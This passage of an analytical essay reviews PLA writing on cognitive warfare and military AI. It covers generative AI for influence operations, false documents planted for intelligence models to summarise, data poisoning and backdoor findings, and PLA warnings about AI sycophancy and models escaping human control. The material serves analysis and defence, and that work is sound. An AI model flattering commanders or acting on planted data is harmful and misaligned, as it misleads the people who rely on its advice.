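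An older Chinese breakdown is more useful for thinking about AI. In August 2003, an article in *PLA Daily* divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and the decisions based on them, and Naganuma finds that authors still use this scheme. "Perception" here meant sensors building a picture of the battlefield. AI now does part of that work, so fooling a target-recognition model would count as a cognitive operation, as would frightening the model's operator or persuading a civilian to vote for a different party.

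The PLA has not settled on what these terms mean. Its official dictionary dates from 2011, before the terms became popular, and the 2019 defence white paper doesn't mention cognitive domain operations. The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University lists six new domains of war, including the deep sea and the polar regions, but not cognition. Outside China, Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) notes that people don't even agree that a cognitive domain exists.

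The PLA practised cognitive warfare before it used the name. In the mid-2000s it developed the "Three Warfares": psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. PLA articles on the cognitive domain from about the same time dealt mainly with how commanders think in wartime, and paid little attention to the internet. After the Arab Spring, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA writers worried from 2013 to 2016 that the United States would use social media to undermine Communist Party rule, and then began to discuss doing the same to others in peacetime. By the late 2010s, cognitive domain operations had become the PLA's main concept for online influence.

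As the concept of cognitive warfare expanded, its targets grew from commanders to include their troops and then whole populations. Commanders and their staffs, the people most likely to depend on military AI, therefore became a smaller part of it.

### AI as the weapon

*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, is the fullest account of how PLA authors want to use generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video). He found that the PLA took little notice of ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after its release. PLA authors then mostly fitted the technology to existing tactics.

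The favourite tool of Chinese writers on cognitive warfare was the social bot, a program that runs a false account on social media. In April 2023, a researcher at a state institute that supplies command systems to the PLA and several co-authors predicted that bots built on ChatGPT could reply to other users and keep up long conversations. Others wrote about "precision cognitive attacks", which use data on people's preferences to tailor messages to individuals or small groups. One article proposed using such messages to divide a society by drawing people into small closed circles.

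The PLA badly needed help with language. In 2019 Li Bicheng, who had spent most of his career at PLA research institutions, wrote an article with a co-author from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations. They complained that the PLA's posts ignored differences of personality, occupation and age, which made them easy to identify and delete. A graduate student had earlier written a guide to making mainland Mandarin look local on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion site. A language model can now adapt the text in seconds. Naganuma thinks the PLA's operations will become considerably harder to defend against if it uses generative AI to overcome its language problem.

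In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. He thought it could if it chose to, since even the original ChatGPT would have met its basic needs. Later evidence makes it even less likely that a lack of suitable models would stop the PLA. By May 2025 PLA and defence-industry procurement documents contained over 150 references to the Chinese company DeepSeek, though some were repeats. In April 2024 a research academy belonging to Norinco, a state arms maker, applied for a patent on using OpenAI's video generator Sora for cognitive warfare. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, as summarised by DefenseScoop (2025), lists "information campaigns" among the military uses of AI in which Beijing kept investing. Neither a patent application nor investment proves that a working capability exists, but together they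 suggest more than idle interest.

The best evidence of intent is a March 2025 article in *Military Art*, a journal that the Central Military Commission oversees and that circulates only within the military. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes the article, two of whose writers work at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. It is a proposal to "incapacitate" an enemy megacity that is plainly Taipei. The PLA would blockade the city, strike its commanders and the infrastructure that supports its forces, and attack its people's will to resist. Deepfakes (convincing forged recordings), content chosen by algorithm and "information munitions" hidden in social media videos would reach soldiers and civilians separately. The article predicts that such attacks would end the fighting quickly.

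The paper carries more weight than a signed article in *PLA Daily*, because it was written for other officers and could be specific, but it isn't doctrine. It shows that serious people in the PLA want to break Taiwan's will to fight and would use AI to do it. It shows much less about attacking AI. The paper lists deepfakes alongside jamming and cyberattacks as ways to degrade Taipei's military information systems, news networks and social media, but in Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga's account it never discusses making a Taiwanese model give wrong answers.

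Biased models are hard to classify. Several PLA authors fear that ChatGPT, trained mostly on Western text, will change how its users think without their noticing. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA text calling on China to build the opposite bias into its own public models, though Chinese censorship rules would tend to produce it anyway. A biased model exploits its users' trust, but nobody has attacked the model itself, since its maker wanted the bias or at least allowed it.

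An outsider who slants someone else's model is attacking it, even if by accident. Jia and Wang (2025), two civilian scholars in Beijing, argue in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security") that AI-made propaganda causes lasting "information pollution". Some of that pollution will end up in the training data of later models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model, and a large propaganda campaign produces far more than that. But ordinary propaganda lacks the carefully repeated trigger that those experiments used, so it would be more likely to shift a model's opinions than to give anyone control of it.

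### AI as the way in

The closest thing to a PLA text on misleading commanders through their machines is a 2013 teaching guide on information operations and psychological warfare, published by the Academy of Military Science before modern AI. One method it lists, in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's translation, is "implanting disinformation and erroneous information into the enemy's information system" so that enemy commanders make wrong decisions. "Information system" probably referred to databases and message traffic, but the method becomes an attack on AI if the system contains a language model that advises the commander.

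Two years earlier, PLA researchers had proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders, also to push an opponent into wrong decisions. The aim is the same, but this attack goes straight to the listener:

| Operation | What it has to fool | Does it depend on the opponent's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bots and tailored posts | The public | No |
| A forged voice giving an order | The officer who hears it | No |
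| Fake documents that a language model summarises | The model, then the analyst | Partly, since people can also fall for them directly |
| An input crafted to fool a recognition model | The model, then the commander | Yes |

Language models are most likely to encounter fake documents in intelligence work. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, examines how the PLA uses generative AI for this work. Haver drew on PLA media, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, which don't necessarily represent official policy. She didn't check whether the systems work as their makers say, and she warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

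Her examples show how false information could spread. A centre at the Academy of Military Science applied to patent a model that reads English-language websites and writes Chinese news briefs for intelligence purposes. Another institute at the academy proposed using a language model to turn online reports into datasets of political and economic events for strategic analysis. An opponent could feed either system false material without hacking anything, by publishing it on a website that the system reads.

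The Norinco academy designed a more ambitious system, a military language model that learns from spies' reports, intercepted signals and satellite imagery as well as open sources. Military specialists filter and check the training dataset. A separate dataset takes in the latest intelligence in real time and helps to build the model's prompts. Haver's summary mentions no human check on this live data, and adding one would slow the system, whose speed is part of its appeal. A false report in the live data could enter a prompt and change the model's answer, even if nobody had tampered with the model itself.

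Summaries can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy will land at a certain port, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a report of preparations there is three times as likely if the landing is real. Each independent report then triples the odds, so three reports raise them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. If all three copy one document, they should count as one report, and the probability should be 25 per cent. If that document is a forgery, the probability should stay at 10 per cent. A model that writes "three sources report preparations at the port" leaves out the fact that the reports share a source, which the commander needs to know. Human staff officers make this mistake too, but they read fewer documents and can usually say where a claim came from.

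Haver judges that the PLA is "likely" concerned that foreign counterintelligence services could use AI-made material to mislead its analysts and make open sources less useful. Recorded Future follows the US intelligence community's scale, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 80 per cent. Haver adds that Chinese services "could" do the same to others, but she gives no probability for this.

The two statements also rest on different evidence. Haver cites Chinese authors who describe the fear. A 2020 *PLA Daily* article warned that rival intelligence agencies might use deepfakes to interfere with one another. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that competitors could forge technical documents to mislead Chinese work on foreign defence technology. A 2024 article from China's main police university raised a similar worry about false information online.

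As evidence that China might do this itself, she cites Chinese hostility to foreign open-source research, PLA interest in influence operations, the Sora patent, and covert Chinese networks that already use generative AI online. These make the idea plausible, but none is a case of Chinese services planting AI-made documents for foreign analysts to find. If they did, obvious victims would include foreigners who study the PLA through its journals and patents.

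The Chinese warnings are good evidence of awareness that an analyst who relies on a language model inherits its errors. But they describe a danger to China. Other PLA writers warn officers against trusting machines too much, also with their own side in mind. It is easy to turn such a warning into an attack plan, so some analysts assume that somebody in China has already done it.

### Takagi's argument

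Much of the foreign interest in the cognitive side of Chinese military AI goes back to *New Tech, New Concepts*, a 2022 article by Takagi, a Japanese army colonel. The article argued that foreigners were studying the technology of intelligentized warfare and missing its purpose. Chinese researchers consistently named cognition as one of its battlefields, but the Pentagon's 2021 report on China, which Takagi considered the most detailed analysis available, defined intelligentized warfare without mentioning cognition.

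He thought China had a practical reason to want such a concept. Invading Taiwan would be difficult, and the surprise missile strikes that might keep American forces away could instead bring the United States fully into the war. Attacking people's minds might win Taiwan without that risk. His main example came from the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang, who imagined a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slipping into a president's or senior commander's room. It would threaten the target or the target's family, possibly with drugs or a future form of mind control. Online disinformation would prepare the public to accept the resulting change of policy.

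Takagi says that this is one man's scenario, not an official plan. He takes it seriously because Pang proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare in 2004 and the government took it up in its 2019 white paper. He concludes from this that Xi Jinping officially adopted Pang's theory. That goes too far, because a government can use a theorist's term without accepting his scenario. The white paper used the term in one line about how war was evolving and, as Naganuma notes, had nothing on cognitive domain operations.

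Whether the subject was neglected depends on where one looks. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote about it in 2019, but as propaganda and psychological warfare, which people who study military AI don't necessarily read about. By 2023 the Pentagon's annual report also covered cognitive domain operations. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga now make a narrower complaint, that American wargames of a conflict over Taiwan seldom include attacks on Taiwan's will to fight.

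Takagi has since moderated his view. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) says that people often misunderstand Chinese cognitive operations as "mind control", and that the most ambitious ideas, such as intimidating senior leaders, "remain largely theoretical". In the *PLA Daily* essays he analysed from 2023 and 2024, writers who discussed AI focused mostly on situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. When they wrote about cognition, they mainly meant persuading the public.

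This doesn't support the claim that China understands how fragile AI is, because Pang's robot works perfectly and nobody deceives anyone else's software. In 2022 Takagi even relayed the criticism that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses and overstate its powers.

### Do such operations change decisions?

Taiwan is the main test case, and China's results there are poor or unclear. Taipei accused the PLA of interfering in its 2018 elections through social media but gave no specific public evidence, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the effect very uncertain. The available evidence suggests that China's efforts around the 2020 election achieved little. Before the January 2024 election, Taiwanese officials said that China's Ministry of State Security was spreading videos with AI-generated voices and fake presenters to attack President Tsai Ing-wen, but the videos seem to have drawn little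 attention.

There are also signs that these campaigns are improving. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that AI-made images from suspected Chinese accounts were getting more engagement from real users than earlier material had. An Australian think tank found a pro-China YouTube campaign that used AI voices and attracted an unusually large audience. But engagement measures attention, and people can watch a video or share it in anger without changing how they vote.

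Wartime effects are even harder to measure. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga point out that studies of Taiwan's will to fight rely on asking people to imagine how they would react. As a historical reason for doubt, Takagi cites the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, who predicted in the 1920s that bombing capital cities would terrify citizens into demanding peace. Takagi writes that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. (Historians still argue about Japan.) He says AI could be like Douhet's bomber, or like the tank in 1940, which defeated France because Germany had worked out how to use it.

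Those who take the threat seriously reply that Beijing keeps spending money on influence operations, so it must think they work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga makes this argument but also suggests that officials may be wasting money on what they think Xi wants. Chinese military analysts credit the other side with remarkable successes. They now argue that American officials predicted a quick end to the war in Ukraine as a "cognitive smoke bomb" to make Russia underestimate the Ukrainians. A simpler explanation is that the officials were wrong, so the PLA's belief in cognitive operations may rest partly on deceptions that never happened.

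Misleading a commander through his software requires fooling fewer people than changing the mind of a whole population, but it can still fail at several points. The false data has to get into the system, survive comparison with other sources, and change the model's advice. The commander then has to follow that advice and make a mistake the attacker can use. If he wrongly concludes that an attack is coming at the northern port, he may move his reserves there, as the attacker hopes, or he may panic and launch his missiles.

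Making users doubt their software is easier than deceiving them, because double-checking alone slows an army down. Forgeries don't have to be convincing, and it may even help the attacker if users catch some of them.

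## What PLA authors write about the weaknesses of their own AI

PLA authors have been warning their own officers about AI since at least 2020, but about different dangers. Some fear that an enemy will tamper with the PLA's AI. Others expect it to fail on its own, because it is immature or because nobody fully understands it. Still others worry mainly that commanders will accept its output without question. These worries need different remedies. Filtering out false data, for example, doesn't make a commander think more critically. Only the first worry shows that an author has thought about attacks on AI.

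### Enemies who supply the data

The May 2020 warning about "toxic data" came from Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020), in *管控好智能化风险* ("Keep the risks of intelligentization under control"), a short piece on *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum page. They list five risks: an arms race, unreliability, machines acting without supervision, wars that start more easily because unmanned weapons are cheap, and the spread of AI weapons to terrorists. They mention toxic data in only one sentence, at the end of the paragraph on unreliability. Xu and Yang don't explain how data becomes toxic or recommend anything that would keep it out.

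The PLA authors' view of the arms race is more useful for guessing what China will do. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states keep pursuing AI they can't yet rely on because no great power dares to fall behind. By this reasoning, an army could field AI that it knows is fragile.

Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) devote most of *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* ("Beware of 'data risks' in operational planning") to enemy deception. Their main example is the Normandy landing of 1944. To hide the landing site, they write, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs.

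A program that estimated the landing site from each area's share of the bombs would have given Calais a probability of 67 per cent and Normandy 33 per cent. Its data would have been accurate, because the bombs really fell, so filtering out false reports would not have helped. The mistake would have been to assume that an enemy bombs places in proportion to his interest in them. The Allies could choose any ratio, and they chose one to mislead anyone counting the bombs.

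Xu and Shi's other example is the battle of Maling, fought in China in the fourth century BC. Sun Bin, the retreating army's strategist, had his soldiers make 100,000 cooking stoves on the first day, 50,000 on the second and 30,000 on the third. Pang Juan, who was chasing him, concluded that more than half of the soldiers had deserted, and hurried into an ambush. Xu and Shi think Pang should also have counted men, equipment, grain, horses and footprints.

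PLA authors expect the tricks that deceive people to work on machines too, because future unmanned weapons will learn from data how to recognise targets and plan strikes. An enemy could move troops around, set up decoys and invent units to produce useless, outdated or duplicated data. A weapon that took in this data might start behaving unintelligently, and a headquarters might fall into a "data trap".

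This is a good description of how to deceive an AI system through its sensors, and Xu and Shi published it four years before Kang and Li's article on counter-AI operations. But it doesn't mention adversarial examples or backdoors. Xu and Shi use "bad data" to mean data that is incomplete, wrongly entered, badly formatted, repeated, out of date or inaccurate, which any staff officer would recognise as a problem. They clearly know that software can be misled, but it is harder to tell whether they know that a trained model can fail on a picture that looks normal to a person.

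Xu and Shi recommend collecting data from more sources and over longer periods, checking it repeatedly, standardising how people enter it, and using AI to identify and filter it. More sources would have helped at Maling, since Sun Bin would have had to fake the footprints too, but they would have helped less before the Normandy landings, when the reconnaissance flights and the bombing both pointed to Calais. Filtering with AI also gives the enemy a second model to fool. Xu and Shi end their article on self-protection by telling the PLA to make bad data of its own and use it to disrupt the other side's decisions.

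### Machines that fail by themselves

Other authors warn about the limits of AI without mentioning an enemy. Zhang (2024) wrote *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* for *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper. The China Maritime Studies Institute, part of the US Naval War College, published the translation in April 2024. The article was part of a series meant to explain intelligentized warfare to naval personnel after Xi's speech at the 2022 party congress. Zhang criticizes both officers who look down on AI and officers who think it can do anything.

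Some of the limits Zhang describes are political. He writes that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which is still politics and bloodshed, and that the soldiers and masses who take part still decide the outcome. This is orthodox Marxism and doesn't identify any technical faults in AI. In the same passage, he predicts that new kinds of weapon systems will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", which he presents as a trend without warning against it. Sailors who also read a companion article from the series would have got mixed advice, because that article, which the institute also translated, praised unmanned forces for, among other things, removing the need for command and control.

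*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human being. Rong and Hu have more standing than most contributors to *PLA Daily*. Both work at the joint operations college of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

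Rong and Hu accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people do, and so might prevent some wars that begin with a miscalculation. But it would be opaque and unpredictable, and nobody would have practical experience of using it. They think this would surround commanders with an "artificial intelligence fog" thicker than the traditional fog of war. Better predictions might also make leaders overconfident and lead them to take desperate gambles. Rong and Hu think it very likely that immature AGI weapons will reach the battlefield, and they doubt that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

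Rong and Hu want humans to keep control and AI to be "aligned" with human values, but don't explain how to do either. They recognize that AGI will deter enemies much less if commanders refuse to let it fire weapons, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if commanders allow it. They leave this as an open question. The attack they urge readers to guard against is an adversary's "AGI surprise strike", which would use AI rather than target it.

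Some warnings are more technical. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily* from 2018 to mid-2026 and found articles with sophisticated discussions of sampling, training data and evaluation. Some warned that a model might direct fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed. For instance, a model trained on many examples of trucks and few of radars may become very good at finding trucks and waste missiles on them while the radars keep working.

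Other articles described a "high score, low ability" trap. An image recogniser trained only on clear-weather pictures of one desert, and tested on more pictures of the same desert, may score 99 per cent and still fail over a wet forest. The usual remedy is to test on data that differs from the training data in the ways wartime data would. The PLA has no recent war to learn from, so it has to guess what those differences will be.

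*人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI is reshaping the command support system of modern war"; Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, October 2026) discusses software that judges whether a strike has destroyed its target. Li and Ji, who work at the same college as Rong and Hu, warn that an algorithm's speed also magnifies the consequences of its misjudgements. They recommend human review and a chain of responsibility that someone can trace afterwards.

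Doing what they ask would take a lot of work. If five per cent of assessments are wrong, a staff that makes 20 a day makes one mistake, while a program that makes 2,000 a day makes 100. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each assessment can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. Checking all 2,000 would take 21 reviewers, and their speed would limit how quickly the results arrived. An army would probably check only a sample, or only the strikes that matter most, and accept the remaining errors. Li and Ji don't discuss which of these it should do.

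### Officers who believe the machine

Worries about trusting computers too much began before the current enthusiasm for AI in command. In May 2020, on the same page as Xu and Yang's article, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang complained that wargames had become less useful as computers took them over. They thought planners should stop treating a simulated result as a prediction, because war is so random that even the average of many runs may be far from what happens. Their unusually concrete remedy was to have computers handle routine matters such as movement and fuel, leave command decisions and damage to people, and have people intervene more often.

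Since then, the standard answer in *PLA Daily* has been that a human commander must have the last word. Lim quotes a 2025 article's reasoning that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This assigns responsibility for mistakes without making the commander more likely to notice them.

Chinese officials can also use the rule to criticise the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that giving AI too much influence over decisions about war, and giving algorithms power over life and death, would erode ethical restraint. The published version of his reply has a headline about preventing a loss of control.

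A month later, *PLA Daily* drew a different lesson from the same war. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a commentary in the newspaper called the campaign the first to use AI in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. The commentary treated this as proof of AI's military value and urged the PLA to adopt it faster. This contrast is a good reason not to read official statements about human control as a sign that China means to adopt military AI slowly. It isn't very surprising, though, since Jiang was answering a question about American conduct and the newspaper was addressing Chinese officers.

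In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when those users are plainly wrong. It comes partly from training that uses people's ratings as the reward, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. According to Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article likewise attributed it to training and human feedback. The article predicted that a sycophantic model would confirm choices officers had already made, by distorting its assessments and ignoring alternatives.

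Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will attack in the north, and he asks a model that he believes is right 80 per cent of the time. If the model is that accurate and its answer doesn't depend on his view, its agreement should raise his estimate to 86 per cent. If it agrees with everything he suggests, its agreement is no evidence and he should stay at 60 per cent. He sees the same words on the screen in both cases. This problem arises without any enemy action, although an enemy who knew what the commander expected could deceive him more easily.

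Sycophancy was already in the news. In the same week, *Workers' Daily* published *当心被AI的“甜言蜜语”牵着走* (2026) ("Don't let AI's sweet talk lead you by the nose"), a comment on chatbots that praise their users' bad ideas. *PLA Daily* may therefore have taken up a public debate rather than a problem found in a command post. *Workers' Daily* recommends telling the model to point out what is wrong, which would work fairly well for officers too. Hiding from the model which plan the commander prefers would work better.

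Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) offer the fullest set of remedies for overtrust in *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* ("Stay positive and rational, and master intelligence while embracing it"), which *PLA Daily* ran in December. They warn that a constantly updated picture of the battlefield can lead a commander to believe he has a "God's-eye view" when deepfakes, polluted data and deceived algorithms have made the fog of war thicker. They say he should cross-check intelligence and stay suspicious of it, and act as the last and most important "gate" when software proposes a plan. If, during the fighting, the system's orders conflict with the logic of the operation's design, he should step in at once and take back the decision.

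Telling officers to overrule a machine makes sense, but conflict with the plan is a poor signal for when to do it. The rule helps when the plan is right and the machine's output is wrong. It does harm when the output reflects something the planners missed, and catching such things is one of the main reasons to have the machine. The rule also doesn't apply when the output wrongly matches the plan, as it would with a sycophantic model or one that the enemy has fed whatever the planners expected. Sun and Li also describe no training for overruling the system, and an officer who has accepted its good advice for a year will probably be slow to reject its first bad advice.

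Sun and Li also worry that commanders will intervene too much. Good networks let a senior commander direct individual units, but if he does so all day, he loses sight of the whole battle. If he delegates too much, units acting on their own may pursue targets in breach of the rules of engagement and even cross political red lines. They recommend "moderate" intervention at key points, which is sensible, but they don't define how much is moderate.

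At a lower level, the PLA's sister force, the People's Armed Police, has at least one practical measure, though for a different problem, the leaking of secrets to the software's owners. He Jialong and Chen Xin (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a source of leaks"), describe a unit in Guangxi where a soldier named Lin wanted a chatbot to plan his fitness training. Lin was about to type in the standards and marking rules for a five-kilometre armed run when his platoon leader stopped him, but told him not to delete the app, because he could still ask general questions about running. The unit now issues cards listing ten things to consider before using AI and ten to check before typing anything in. The article doesn't mention checking whether the chatbot's advice is any good, and reports that Lin's results improved.

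### A source of bad data that nobody mentions

Inflated reports from officers may be the most important weakness, and PLA authors can't write about it. Since about 2023, Xi has removed much of the PLA's senior leadership. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that everything is going well. Decision support systems then use inflated reports about readiness, supplies and training as data.

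No enemy has to plant this false data, and cross-checking won't remove it if every unit exaggerates in the same direction. If each of ten brigades reports that 90 per cent of its vehicles work when the true figure is 70 per cent, the average of the ten reports is still 90 per cent. Lim adds that the data harms some programs more than others. A program that finds submarines from sonar recordings doesn't use readiness reports, but one that advises on whether to start an operation probably does.

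*PLA Daily* discusses both falsified data and the data that AI needs, but Lim's search found no article connecting the two through officers who misreport because of the purges. The authorities know about false reporting, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. Lim suggests that either nobody has made the connection or nobody is allowed to print it because it would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. He thinks public sources can't settle which explanation is right, but notes that in either case the PLA can't debate the problem in its newspaper.

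The second explanation seems more likely for at least some officers, because the connection isn't hard to see for people who already write about skewed samples and punish each other for false reports. It also suggests a general limit to what *PLA Daily* can reveal about weaknesses, because the newspaper only prints warnings that don't embarrass anyone important.

### Borrowed warnings

Many of the warnings come from foreign sources. Rong and Hu rely on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for the danger of losing control, the writer Yuval Noah Harari for the power of language, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey for the causes of war. They also cite wargame research at "Cornell University" in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Their English translator traced this to a study by researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions, who had posted it on a website that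 Cornell hosts. Press reports had also attributed the study to Cornell, so Rong and Hu probably knew it from the press.

Li and Ji base almost their whole article on foreign systems, including Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone and satellite data into one picture, and Israel's Lavender, which rated people as suspected militants and caused great controversy over the risk to civilians. Xu and Shi quote an American lesson from the Iraq war, that useless information flooded intelligence organisations at every level. The battle of Maling is a Chinese example, but every Chinese officer already knows the story.

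PLA authors who learned of these weaknesses from foreign research are still aware of them. But ten Chinese articles may repeat two or three foreign findings, so they shouldn't count as ten independent discoveries. Rong and Hu, Xu and Shi, Sun and Li, and Li and Ji also don't describe any Chinese military system that failed. Secrecy could explain this, because an enemy could use an honest report of a failed trial to choose what to attack.

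The articles vary widely in how specific they are. Sun and Li's principle, "Humans lead, humans and machines cooperate", is close to a slogan. The warnings about skewed training data and misleading test scores are specific enough for an engineer to act on. Xu and Shi fall in between, with a precise idea of deception but a vague idea of the software. The articles give the most detail about errors in data and the least about what a commander should do once he suspects one.

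### Civilian warnings

Civilian bodies have published some of the clearest Chinese warnings. On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about data poisoning. It said that harmful output rises by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of a model's training text is false, and by 7.2 per cent when only 0.001 per cent is false.

These figures match those in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, an American study that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The researchers replaced a small part of the training text for fairly small language models with medical misinformation, then counted how often the models gave medically harmful answers. The ministry turned a result about medical text into a general rule about AI. The percentages wouldn't carry over to a radar classifier,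 or even to a much larger language model, since Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025 under the guidance of the national internet regulator. It covers the technical risks more systematically, including poisoned training data, adversarial attacks and people losing control of AI. The framework and the ministry's warning show that the Chinese state knows attackers can corrupt AI.

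The ministry's statement and the framework are weaker evidence about the PLA, which doesn't take orders from civilian ministries or regulators. The ministry was addressing the public, and the framework is mainly for companies and other civilian users. PLA officers can read both, but neither shows that anyone has tested a missile brigade's software for backdoors.

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is closer to the people who command the PLA. In November 2026 its essay *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Rong and Hu had asked in *PLA Daily* almost two years earlier whether people could control such machines. If the Party believes this, it has a reason to be careful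 about giving AI control of weapons. But the danger in the essay is AI that becomes too capable for its owners to control, which is a different problem from AI that an enemy can fool with decoys and false data.

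## What systematic reviews of Chinese military writing found

Four reviews published between 2021 and 2026 examine Chinese military writing on AI systematically, though some are stricter than others. In a systematic review, the reviewer first chooses the publications, dates and search terms, then reads everything the search returns and reports what was common and what was rare. This guards against selective quotation, because someone who picks articles one at a time can find a Chinese officer who says almost anything about AI.

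All four reviews found Chinese authors who know that AI can fail and that an enemy can make it fail. Together, the reviews are better evidence of this awareness than any single article, because the reviewers read different publications from different years, and no article should appear in two samples. But the reviewers disagree about whether PLA authors discuss the risk that AI will start a war or make one worse.

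### The four samples

The earliest review was *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by Pollpeter and Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organisation. They searched six official outlets for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", found 52 articles, and coded each by theme. About 36 came from *PLA Daily*, and writers at the Academy of Military Science produced over a quarter of the 52. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that these outlets don't publish research, so technical questions get little space, and that the articles may not reflect the AI the PLA is developing.

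Bresnick, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used academic journals instead. He searched a large Chinese database for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired a term for AI with "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He discarded the irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 papers in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Affiliates of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear military links, and one from researchers at government ministries.

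Journal authors seldom criticise the PLA openly, so Bresnick also counted their recommendations as signs of weakness. If an engineer wrote that China should develop better sensors, Bresnick took this as evidence that the engineer thought Chinese sensors were inadequate. This is often a fair guess, but people also recommend improving things that already work.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, the Japanese colonel who had earlier written about cognitive warfare, reviewed every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, instead of choosing articles with search terms. Of these, 132 (about 36 per cent) mentioned intelligentization. His sample is the only one of the four that shows how common the subject was in a whole body of writing. He counted 40 articles on using AI for military decisions,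 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognitive domain operations and 10 on situational awareness. He doesn't explain how he sorted the articles or discuss the limits of relying on one newspaper.

Takagi started with 2023 because Xi had spoken about intelligentization at the party congress in October 2022. Xi had also called for faster intelligentization at the previous congress, in 2017, though Takagi mistakenly says that congress did not mention it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their sample on the day of that 2017 speech. Both samples therefore start after a call from Xi, when *PLA Daily* was likely to print many articles on the subject.

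In the most recent review, RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues covered more than 100 journal and news articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. They list 16 journals, most of them technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and added to the list as they worked. They also searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword. Because many journals don't put full texts online, the researchers sometimes had to rely on abstracts or summaries. They acknowledge that what academics publish may differ from what the PLA does.

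| Review | Articles | Period | Sources | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 | October 2017 to December 2020 | Six official outlets, mainly *PLA Daily* | Two terms for AI in war |
| Bresnick | 130, of which 59 in detail | 2020 to 2022 | Academic journals | AI paired with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability; then obstacles |
| Takagi | About 370, of which 132 on intelligentization | 2023 | *PLA Daily* theory articles | Every article |
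| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news media | Chosen journals and keyword searches |

None of the reviewers set out to study attacks on an opponent's AI. For example, neither Pollpeter and Kerrigan nor Bresnick lists the Chinese for "counter-AI operations" among the search terms. If the reviews contain little about such attacks, that may be because the reviewers weren't looking for them.

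### How an enemy could make AI fail

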